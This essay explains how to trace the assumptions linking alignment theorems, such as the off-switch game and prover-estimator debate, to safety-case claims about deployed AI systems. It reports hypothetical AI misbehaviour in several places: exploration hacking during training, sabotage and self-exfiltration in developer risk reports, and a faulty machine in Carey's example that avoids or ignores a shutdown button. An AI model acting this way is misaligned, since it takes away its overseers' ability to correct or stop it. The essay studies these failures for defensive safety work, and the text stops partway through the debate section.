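# Tracing inference chains from theoretical alignment results to safety-case claims

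## What a safety case needs and what a theorem supplies

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists automotive systems, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that adopted them later. Since about 2024, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have begun writing similar documents. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, meanwhile prove theorems about idealised agents, games and training methods.

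A theorem of this kind is never enough on its own to justify trusting a product. To get from the theorem to a claim about a real system, further statements must also be true about the system, the people who run it and the world around it. Tracing the inference chain means listing all of these statements and recording what support each one has.

### The parts of a safety case

The top-level claim in a safety case is that a particular system, in a particular use, meets a particular standard of safety. That standard is rarely zero risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. It also distinguishes developing a model (designing, training and fine-tuning it, and adding safeguards) from deploying it (releasing it to certain users or using it for certain real-world tasks).

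*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains two further choices that define the setting, drawing on what Long has learnt among safety researchers at the University of York. Designers draw a system boundary around the parts of the world they answer for, and they state an operational design domain, the environmental conditions under which they vouch for the system. If the boundary is too tight, the argument leaves out some risks, and if it is too wide, the designers have to answer for things they cannot control.

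Engineers often lay out the rest as a diagram. One common notation has three kinds of box, for claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a clinic wants to run an AI model on a single office computer to summarise patient records. A case with four boxes might go like this:

- Claim: no patient record leaves the clinic through this computer during office use.
- Argument: records leave computers over networks, so a computer without a network cannot leak them.
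- Subclaim: this computer has no working network connection.
- Evidence: a technician's signed report from Monday, according to which she removed the wireless card and every attempt to connect failed.

The argument depends on the network being the only way out. Engineers write this down as a side-claim, which is a claim about why the subclaims or evidence are enough to justify the claim above them. A receptionist with a USB stick has another way out, so this side-claim is false. The stick is a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might fail. Replacing the clinic's computer with a newer one on Wednesday would also be a defeater, in this case for Monday's report.

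Real safety cases sometimes lack the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. In the clinic example, this would mean citing the technician's report as direct support for the top claim. Even if the report were flawless, a reader could not tell whether anybody had considered USB sticks.

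The example also contains two different kinds of inference. The top claim follows logically from the subclaim and the side-claim, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of those premises. New facts cannot undo that logical step. The technician's report, however, only makes the subclaim likely. She may have missed a second network adapter, and discovering one would undo the inference from her report to the subclaim, even if everything she reported was accurate.

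### What a theorem is about

A theorem typically has the form "for every object x of a certain kind, if x satisfies hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, then x has property P". The proof establishes this conditional, but it doesn't establish that any particular object satisfies the hypotheses, which for a physical system is an empirical question.

Take a standard result about training. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, a score for how badly it does. The basic method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves those numbers a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Now let f be a function that is convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped (a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph), and let its gradient change by at most L times the distance moved. Let x* be a point where f is lowest. Then gradient descent with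 step size 1/L, starting from x₀, arrives after k steps at a point xₖ with

f(xₖ) − f(x*) ≤ L‖x₀ − x*‖² / 2k.

Doubling the number of steps halves the worst-case gap. This is a real guarantee, but it concerns only a function and a sequence of points, not datacentres, users or harm.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, Pfau noted that proofs of efficient convergence exist for convex losses, but that the models now in use are usually outside that setting. Even if the loss were convex, the chips would round their numbers and a contractor could load the wrong training schedule, so the actual training run could differ from the one the theorem describes. A low loss on the training tasks also doesn't establish that the risk to the public is acceptable.

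Theorems in alignment theory have the same form, with other objects in place of f, such as players in a game or agents with a fixed ranking of outcomes. A conjecture also has this form but lacks a proof, and it can still be useful. Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but computers have checked it past a billion billion without finding an exception, and a person could reasonably switch on a machine whose safety depended only on its being true. A conjecture about neural networks stated last year has no comparable record. In both cases, a safety case must still connect the conjecture to the real system, as it would a theorem, and must also account for the doubt about whether the conjecture is true.

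### Bridging assumptions and their status

A bridging assumption is any statement, beyond the theorem itself, that must be true for the theorem to support the safety claim. Some connect the mathematical object to the machine, for example that the function f describes this training run. Others are that the theorem's hypotheses hold, or that property P is enough for safety in the setting at hand. The trace is the full written list of steps and bridging assumptions from the theorem or conjecture to the safety claim.

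Each bridging assumption has a step status, which is one of four labels. The examples below come from an imagined trace about a model trained to answer questions honestly.

| Status | What stands behind the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A proof | If the chance of error on each question is at most ε, then n questions bring at most εn errors on average |
| Measured | Data | The training loss has stopped falling |
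| Argued | Reasoning alone | A model that is honest where people can check its answers is also honest where they cannot |
| Open | Nothing yet | During training, the model did not avoid trying behaviour that would have earned it a higher score |

An unproven step is a bridging assumption with any of the last three labels. The term does not distinguish a step supported by years of data from one with no support. An assumption known to be false, such as convexity for a large neural network, gets no label because the trace breaks there.

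The second and fourth rows are separate worries, though they look similar. The fourth describes exploration hacking, in which a model steers its own training by never trying the behaviour that training would reward. If a model did this, the loss curve would still flatten, since training cannot reinforce what the model never does. A good measurement in row two is therefore no evidence against exploration hacking. The result in the proved row bounds the expected number of errors but not where they fall, which a sufficiently capable model might be able to choose.

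### Why measure the distance

A theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" helps a safety case only if X is easier to believe than the system's safety was to begin with. Nobody can judge that while part of X is unstated. A theorem can still help if some of its hypotheses don't hold exactly. For example, a proof that some software stays under human control in a Newtonian world could be strong evidence about the same software in the real world, which is not Newtonian. But the claim that the difference doesn't matter is then a bridging assumption, and somebody has to argue for it.

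Another reason to write a safety case is to decide what to work on. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme of safety-case sketches, which are partial cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. Its researchers thought full cases for such models were not yet possible. They wanted the sketches to be detailed even where the details were guesses, because readers can check a detailed sketch for gaps more easily than a high-level argument.

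The institute's alignment team has since built a research programme around these holes. As Pfau describes it, the team starts from the claim that a model is safe to use over some range of problems and asks what would have to be true for that claim to hold. His worked example is a sketch built on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human, or a model of one, judges. One branch of the sketch is the theoretical claim that every equilibrium of the training game is honest. An equilibrium is a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy. Another branch is the empirical claim that training actually reached such an equilibrium. Pfau places this approach between testing alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and full verification, which is a proof that a given model meets its specification on every possible input. Full verification would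 be the best outcome but looks very hard.

At the bottom of the sketch are problems that a specialist can take away and work on, and the team funds outside researchers to do so. Pfau's examples include these:

- Show that a trained network's performance survives small changes to its weights, as evidence against exploration hacking. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights behave alike, might supply the tools.
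- Build tools that look inside a well-behaved model and find the nearby inputs on which it would behave badly.
- Rule out that a model whose answers all look good one at a time is steering a research project away from some direction over thousands of queries.

The approach relies on the pieces fitting back together. Feakins and colleagues object to the related practice of writing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages of development affect one another. Their objection has some force here too. A solution to the second problem closes a gap in the debate sketch only if it works on the kind of model that debate training produces, and the person who solved it may never have studied such a model. Writing down the whole trace can at least expose that mismatch.

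A commenter in an online discussion of formal approaches to alignment proposed a lighter method, which is to make a table with alignment approaches as rows and assumptions as columns. The table would mark which assumptions each approach needs, and the approaches would be ranked by how well grounded their assumptions are taken together. Researchers would then make progress by replacing a broad assumption with a better-grounded one. The commenter's example of a broad assumption was that purely self-supervised learning (training a model to predict parts of its data from other parts) does not produce strategic behaviour. The commenter thought this assumption was almost certainly unjustifiable in the real world but still a good place to start reasoning from. The table would be quick to draw up because it would use each approach's main argument in ordinary language and ignore the finer levels.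 However, it would depend heavily on what the person making it counts as one assumption.

Long is more sceptical. He argues that it isn't clear how to use the safety engineers' methods on highly capable AI systems, or whether they work there, because trying to do so immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. He identifies these with the questions of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are. If he is right, some items in a trace will be impossible to label, because nobody can yet state them precisely enough to test or prove.

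### What developers' own documents rest on

Frontier developers have published several documents that are safety cases or closely resemble them, but these rely on a different kind of evidence. In autumn 2025, Anthropic released a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. "Sabotage" here includes a model tampering with the results of safety experiments or stealing its own weights. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says his team avoided calling the report itself a "safety case" because in other industries the term implies methods grounded in decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

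The team had planned three independent arguments: the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend any, and the company would catch it if it tried. None of the three quite held. Without monitoring, current models can already do considerable harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign aims, but could not rule out a rare lapse in a single conversation. And no frontier lab had all the monitoring infrastructure that the third argument needs. So the team listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, defended a few dozen small claims about the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring, and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway to explain how the claims together imply a low risk. In the last months, the team spent most of its time asking who would notice if the model did something strange, and how fast they would respond. A file-permissions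 problem that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter in two or three of the pathways.

Anthropic has since made such documents routine. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its threat models, evidence, mitigations and risk analyses, according to the blogger Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

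OpenAI came to the term later and from the side of training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, ask for:

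- reviews of training data, by hand and by AI agents;
- checks on whether models recognise that they are under test;
- attacks on the company's own sandboxes, using models from the training run;
- tamper-proof records of what agents did;
- live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomed the list but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

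By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again lists isolation, monitoring, alignment evaluations and continual red-teaming, in which strong models try to break out of their containment. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four are empirical claims about particular models and training runs.

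No alignment theorem appears as a premise in any of these accounts. They describe only the main lines of argument, so a long risk report could still contain a proved lemma somewhere. Still, it would be strange for Bowman to leave out a theorem that was important to the nine pathway arguments.

The absence of theorems is understandable. In 2024 AISI wrote that arguments from capability tests were sufficient for severe risks such as loss of control, because existing models lacked the abilities those risks require. Developers who could make that argument didn't need a theorem. A year later Bowman called the capability argument "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage, and safety arguments have since come to rely much more on monitoring, containment and tests of behaviour. Feakins and colleagues criticise arguments based on such tests for justifying deployment by the developer's failure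 to find problems, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this, since they concern how a model is trained. A theorem about a training method would go further if its bridging assumptions were reasonably sound, because it would give a reason to expect safe behaviour before anyone ran a test. AISI's 2024 list of the evidence it expected in future safety cases included mathematical arguments for why methods work, alongside red-team results and facts about the organisation, but developers have so far supplied the other kinds of evidence and not the mathematical arguments.

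## How to write out every step between a theorem and a safety claim

Writing a trace takes five steps:

1. State the theorem with all its hypotheses, including the ones tucked away in definitions.
2. State the safety claim, and name the system, the setting and the threshold for "safe enough".
3. Work down from the claim by asking what would establish it, and up from the theorem by asking what it implies about anything real.
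4. Wherever two statements are meant to join, ask what else must be true for the upper one to follow from the lower. Write it down.
5. Give each addition a status: proved, measured, argued or open.

Most of the work is in the fourth step. A small theorem about shutdown, which a reader can check by hand, is enough to illustrate all five steps.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot R is considering an action that a human H may want to stop. R moves first and can act at once, bypassing H, announce the action and wait while H either allows it or switches R off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to H,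 and U may be negative. H knows U, while R has only a probability distribution over it. Being off is worth 0, and R chooses the option with the highest expected value for H.

Let Δ be the value of waiting minus the value of R's best alternative. Theorem 1 in the paper has two parts. If H is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, then Δ is never negative. If R also assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, then Δ is strictly positive. This is because H's decision gives R information it lacks. She switches R off only when U is negative, so R loses nothing by missing the action.

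Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now let H make mistakes at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting earns 1 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake, so waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e.

This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. If H never errs, waiting is worth 0.4 more than acting. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.1, so R acts without consulting her.

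The same calculation works for any probability p above one half that the action is good. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e, so waiting is better only if e < 1 − p. R therefore defers only if it thinks H is less likely to be wrong than R is. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan defers only to someone it expects to be wrong less than 1% of the time. Refusing to defer can be desirable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

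Both p and e are R's own estimates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly describes the robot's distribution over U as a subjective belief. So a robot that thinks its manager is guessing will not defer to her, even if she never makes mistakes.

Theorem 1 explicitly assumes that the human, H, is rational and that the belief of the robot, R, covers both positive and negative values of U. The other hypotheses are built into the rules of the game: there is only one decision, H knows U, waiting carries no penalty, the switch works, R maximises expected value for H, and H's choice is R's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last one an important limitation, since a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. They also prove a result for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake,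 but it assumes that R's belief follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which is one more hypothesis to trace for anyone who uses that result.

Some theorists make this step easier by numbering their conditions. *Human Control* (2023), for example, lists four for a related result about agents that learn a person's goals by watching what the person does. Two of them are that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the human has observed. A tracer can copy such a list into the trace, but she must still check the definitions for other conditions.

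### The safety claim

The claim "The deployed assistant will accept shutdown" is too vague to trace. Suppose the assistant is a language-model program that orders stock for a warehouse, and a duty manager can stop any order. A usable version would be: "During this version's first year in the purchasing office, at most one order in 1,000 goes out after the manager has pressed stop or before she has had a chance to."

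Writing this sentence requires decisions about scope and acceptable failures. It covers orders but not the emails the assistant sends to suppliers, and it allows a few failures, which somebody has to agree are tolerable.

Working down from the safety claim, we find that it holds if the assistant waits for the manager on at least 999 orders in 1,000 and the stop button never fails. If the button sometimes fails, the two kinds of failure together can affect at most 1 order in 1,000. Working up, we start with the theorem, which implies that waiting is the best choice for R, an idealised robot facing a single decision. The missing steps are those that lead from "waiting is best for R" to "this program waits".

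### Finding what is missing at a join

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked out a general scheme for arguments. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra's *The future of goal-based assurance cases* describes it as the basis of their method for safety cases. A claim rests on grounds, which are specific facts. A warrant is the general reasoning that leads from the grounds to the claim, and backing is whatever supports the warrant. Say the manager reviewed 200 past orders whose outcomes were known and misjudged 12. These facts are grounds for the claim that she will misjudge about 6% of next year's orders. The warrant is that people judge new orders about as well as old ones, and a study comparing the two would be backing. The fourth step of the procedure amounts to asking for the warrant.

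Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, regards Toulmin's influence on safety engineers as unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with disputes in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on the premises, and his scheme doesn't separate the reasoning from the subject matter. Logic separates the two, so B follows from A and "A implies B" whatever A and B are about. A reviewer who has checked the form can then spend the rest of her time on whether A is true. A trace needs this separation because people who can check a proof rarely know how a purchasing office runs.

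Natural language deductivism is a way to write out every step of an argument without using symbols. The rule is to treat an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof and write in any missing premises. Shecaira (2018) quotes an example from the philosopher Groarke, "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted." The missing premise is that politicians are not to be trusted. Adding it makes the step valid and shows the reader which part is doubtful. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, adopted this way of reading them.

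Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to a frontier AI model. One claim in their hypothetical case is that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover the activities this involves, from monitoring incidents to running an emergency protocol. These establish the seven-day limit only together with a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. A reviewer who suspects that a report might wait in somebody's inbox can reject that side-claim specifically.

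Barrett and colleagues say a case is logically sound only if every deductive step is valid and every step from evidence crosses a credibility threshold fixed beforehand. They also recommend using only two deductive rules, because people rarely misapply them: joining statements with "and", and inferring B from A and "A implies B".

Some philosophers object to filling in missing premises. *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy* argues that reconstructing an argument as deductive is justified only where the arguer is aiming at that standard, or ought to be. *The Problem of Missing Premises* warns that people tend to rebuild arguments to be cogent in the ways they would like. Neither objection is a problem for a developer completing her own safety case, since she ought to be aiming at the deductive standard. They matter more when a tracer starts from someone else's theorem. Hadfield-Menell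 and colleagues presented their game as an abstract model and hoped its main lessons would generalise, but they made no claims about warehouses. A tracer should therefore mark which assumptions she added.

*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives five standard steps from the structure of real cases, to help engineers see what kind of premise is missing. Each step typically needs a side-claim.

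| Block | What it does | Example from the warehouse | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The assistant waits on weekday orders and on weekend orders | Every order is one or the other |
| Substitution | Carries a claim over from one thing to another | R waits in the game, so the assistant waits in the office | The two are alike in everything that affects waiting |
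| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Accepts shutdown" becomes "at most one order in 1,000…" | Meeting the precise claim is enough to count as accepting shutdown |
| Calculation | Computes one claim from others | Waiting is worth 0.6 − e | H errs equally often on good and bad actions |
| Evidence incorporation | Rests a claim directly on evidence | The manager misjudged 12 orders out of 200 | The record of the trial is accurate |

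Side-claims for decomposition are easy to get wrong. Rushby points out that showing an aircraft's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aircraft is safe. A time limit, however, can be checked part by part. If three parts of a system take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole meets a limit of 10 milliseconds, provided that whatever connects the parts adds no more than 1.

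Alignment theorems rely mostly on substitution. One use Rushby lists is to argue that a property of a model also holds for the real system because the two are adequately "equivalent" (his quotation marks). For the warehouse, nearly all the difficulty is in showing this equivalence, and a tracer should break the claim into as many separate assumptions as she can find.

Most uses of data also involve a hidden substitution. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what it means. For example, "She misjudged 12 of 200 past orders" is a measured claim, from which someone might infer the useful claim "She will misjudge fewer than 40% of the assistant's orders." That inference fails if the assistant's orders are harder to judge than the past ones.

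The order of the assumptions matters too, because some make sense only if others are true. For example, "x/y is greater than 3" makes sense only if y isn't zero. Rushby suggests reading each assumption as though the earlier ones in the same step are true, which also prevents circular arguments. So "the assistant has an estimate of the manager's error rate" should come before any assumption about the estimate's size.

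### Whether the effort pays

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that the benefits of this kind of rigour outweigh its drawbacks. He surveyed twenty papers that propose formalising safety or similar arguments, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. The drawbacks are clearer, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all have to use a safety case, and many of them can't read formal logic.

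Graydon also doubts that formal checking catches the mistakes people actually make. From the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers, the logic programming language Prolog derives that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The inference is formally valid, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the side of a river in the second. An earlier review of three real safety arguments found 45 fallacies, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons and 10 of ambiguous language. In his reading, none of the seven types found was strictly a flaw of form, the only kind a proof checker can detect. One can make any argument deductive by strengthening a premise, for example from "hazard identification was done adequately" to "all hazards have been identified", but he thinks this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere.

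Much of this criticism is aimed at symbolic notation and machine checking, which a trace doesn't need. The theorem at the bottom is already formal, and the rest can stay in English, as in the seven-day example. A trace is largely meant to move uncertainty, from a vague word like "adequately" to an explicit premise like "all hazards have been identified", which a reader can test by trying to think of another hazard. The Desert Bank example is a good reason to write out the joins. "Shutdown" could mean one thing in a theorem and another in an office, just as "bank" has two meanings in that example, and the difference is easier to notice in a sentence asserting that the two are the same.

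Software may eventually help with this too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe using language models to translate claims into a standard vocabulary so that a program can check them for consistency, and cite *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) for the technique. This check might catch the two banks if someone had given them separate entries in the vocabulary.

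Still, this reply doesn't provide the measurements Graydon asked for. He proposed experiments in which volunteers would review arguments in different forms while the experimenters recorded how long they took and what they missed. The same experiments would suit traces, because a list of forty side-claims could easily be worse than two pages of prose if nobody reads it to the end.

### Seven kinds of bridging assumption

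The blocks describe the form of a step, but a tracer also needs to know where to look for bridging assumptions. For alignment theorems, these assumptions fall roughly into seven kinds, which can serve as a working checklist.

- The proof is correct. Papers sometimes contain errors, and many print only a sketch of the proof.
- The hypotheses hold of the system. Every "if" in the theorem has to be true of the real thing, or near enough.
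- The formal terms match real properties. The event that the theorem calls "off" has to be the event that the operator cares about.
- The bounds are usable at real sizes. An advantage can be provably positive and still too small to affect anything.
- Training reaches the object described. The theorem may concern an optimal agent, whereas the developer has whatever came out of training.
- The property lasts in deployment. The users, the data and the model itself can all change after the tests.
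- The property is enough for safety. A system might have it and do the harm in some other way.

The kinds overlap. For example, "R maximises expected value for H" is a hypothesis of the off-switch theorem, but whether it holds for a real assistant is a question about training. Filing it under training is more useful, because the people who could settle it work on training.

Assumptions that are only "near enough" to true also need care. The assumption that H has a fixed error rate e is surely false of any real manager, who will slip more often on close calls. *Understanding* (2026) calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Elgin, and proposes justifying them with side-claims. Here the side-claim would be "treating her error rate as fixed does not change which option is best", and it replaces the false assumption in the trace.

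### The trace for the warehouse assistant

The table below traces the argument for an imagined warehouse, using the two-valued game. The number of lines depends on how finely you divide the argument into steps.

| Kind | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | In the game, waiting is worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1 | Proved |
| Hypotheses | The manager can usually tell a good order from a bad one | Measured |
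| Hypotheses | The assistant's estimate of her error rate is close to the true rate | Open |
| Hypotheses | The assistant gives real weight to the possibility that its order is bad | Open |
| Terms | Pressing stop cancels an order before it reaches the supplier | Measured |
| Bounds | The advantage of waiting exceeds the cost of the manager's time | Argued |
| Training | The trained assistant picks the option with the highest expected value for the firm | Open |
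| Lasting | The assistant does not grow so sure of its orders that waiting stops paying | Open |
| Enough | The assistant has no other way to place an order, such as through another program | Argued |
| Enough | One failure in 1,000 orders is tolerable for this warehouse | Argued |

The one proved line is secure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print only a sketch of their proof, but the arithmetic above is a complete proof for the case of two possible values. In examples like this, the proof is the least worrying step.

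The claim allows only one failure in 1,000 orders, so it isn't enough for the assistant to have doubts on average. If the manager is wrong 6% of the time, she is worth consulting only on orders where the assistant's own doubt is above 6%. For a routine delivery of packing tape, its doubt might be 1%, and then the theorem's reasoning favours sending the order without asking. A better assistant would consult her less often. The threshold falls when the stakes are higher. If a bad order costs ten times what a good one earns, waiting is the better choice even for an assistant that is 97% sure, but a warehouse also places many routine orders like the one for packing tape.

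A penalty for waiting has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure of an order and the manager never errs. The advantage of waiting is then 0.001, and if the time she spends on each order is worth 0.01, that outweighs the advantage. The theorem still holds, because the game has no penalty for waiting.

One possible response is to keep the assistant artificially unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the agent's value, because underconfidence makes an agent ineffective, even though an overconfident agent is hard to correct. The loss was steeper when the agent had more options, and a purchasing assistant has thousands.

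Deference in this framework depends on the human's instruction being informative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the agent as treating shutdown as evidence that being off is better, and records a debate over whether this is a feature or a bug. This conditional deference may well be a feature when the assistant is buying packing tape, since the firm gains if the assistant doesn't defer when it is right and the manager is wrong. But it is a weakness when used to support a claim about shutdown, because the claim makes no exception for mistaken managers.

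### An assumption that fails

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how the line about giving real weight to a bad outcome can fail, though it looks harmless because the design is about uncertainty. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.

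In his example, a number θ stands for what the human wants. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The machine is given this formula and learns about θ from her instructions. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error changes the machine's formula to 2 + 52θ, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

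This faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and still updates on what the human tells it. However, 2 and 54 are both better than 1 and better than the 0 for being off, so no instruction can change its choice. The disaster happens 5% of the time, when the sign error coincides with θ = 1. It contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the total is negative whatever the human does. Carey then added a state along the risky course in which the human can order a shutdown, but the faulty machine ignored the order and the total stayed negative.

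In the terms of the off-switch game, the faulty machine has p = 1. Waiting would be the better choice only if e were below zero, which is impossible. The earlier theorems remain true, but they assume the machine has correct beliefs about what the human wants. A machine with the wrong formula doesn't have those beliefs, and its uncertainty, though large, is about the wrong thing.

The 10% is a stipulation, so the example is not evidence of how often real systems contain such errors. It does show that the assistant's uncertainty is not enough to establish this line of the trace. Carey adds that people want a shutdown button for the occasions when everything else has gone wrong, and an error in the machine's objective is much more likely then than usual. The assumption is therefore weakest in the cases that the safety claim is mainly about.

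He suggests hard-coding the response to shutdown. If the machine always obeys the order, the human can recommend the safe alternative and press the button if the machine heads for the other option. A sound machine then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an expected value of 0.9. This works only if the machine can't avoid the button, because the faulty machine will take a detour around the state where the button works if one exists.

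Adjusting the rewards didn't solve this in Carey's examples. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly working machine shut down. If the reward exactly matches what the machine loses by shutting down, whether it shuts down is left to chance, because even a trivial gain leads it to avoid the button. Carey concludes that the goal should be a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, inside a system that has no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to keep it, even when much of the rest of the system is faulty.

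*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single stream of reward can meet all five requirements on a standard list for accepting correction, across a class of problems where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. The paper proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. That might give the warehouse a better theorem to start from. But a programmer can put a sign error into a safety reward too, so the trace would still need a line stating that the safety reward has no sign error.

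For the warehouse, hard-coding would mean that the purchasing software holds every order until the manager releases it. The argument could then drop the theorem and the lines about the assistant's beliefs, its training and the value of waiting. It would still have to show that this lock works and that the assistant has no other way to order. If the assistant does have another way, its incentives matter again, and the argument needs everything it dropped.

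## A full trace from a debate theorem to a claim about a deployed research agent

Debate is a harder test of the method than the warehouse example, and both ends of the trace already exist. One group of researchers has proved a theorem about a form of debate, and an overlapping group, mostly at AISI, has written a safety-case sketch for an AI agent trained using that form of debate.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

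Developers train a model by rewarding good answers, but they can't do this reliably when the answers are too hard for them to judge. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which developers only have to judge a small part of the answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a large software change. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human can settle this dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the change. Debates of this kind are recursive. In each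 round the debaters split the disputed claim into subclaims and continue with one of them, until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

A dishonest debater can exploit the splitting by putting a flaw where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up unplanned in experiments. For example, let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that x isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one (RSA encryption depends on this).

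The dishonest debater now splits the numbers from 2 up to √x into three ranges and claims that each contains no factor of x. Exactly one of the three claims is false. Both debaters know her argument is wrong, but her opponent has to pick out the false claim to win, and he can only guess. If they split three times, he guesses right every time in only one debate out of 27, and she wins the other 26.

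An earlier protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, but it avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion, so the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For the software change, they would have to write documentation that already answers every objection the second model might raise.

### Prover-estimator debate

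The newer protocol keeps the recursion but makes the opponent's job easier. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to state how likely the subclaims are to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue, and she gains only if she can tell in which direction Bob's probabilities are wrong.

In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the three ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his opening estimate that x is almost certainly not prime. His answer is vague, since he gives every range a one-in-three chance when each either contains a factor or doesn't. But Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which of his probabilities are too high, and on average she gains nothing by challenging them.

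With three levels of splitting and stakes that double from round to round, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns 1/16 if it matches her answer.
2. Alice calls Bob's probability for the current claim too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob states probabilities for those.
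3. A random draw from his new probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and this settles the claim. Alice gains on average if his new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction she called, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they go back to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

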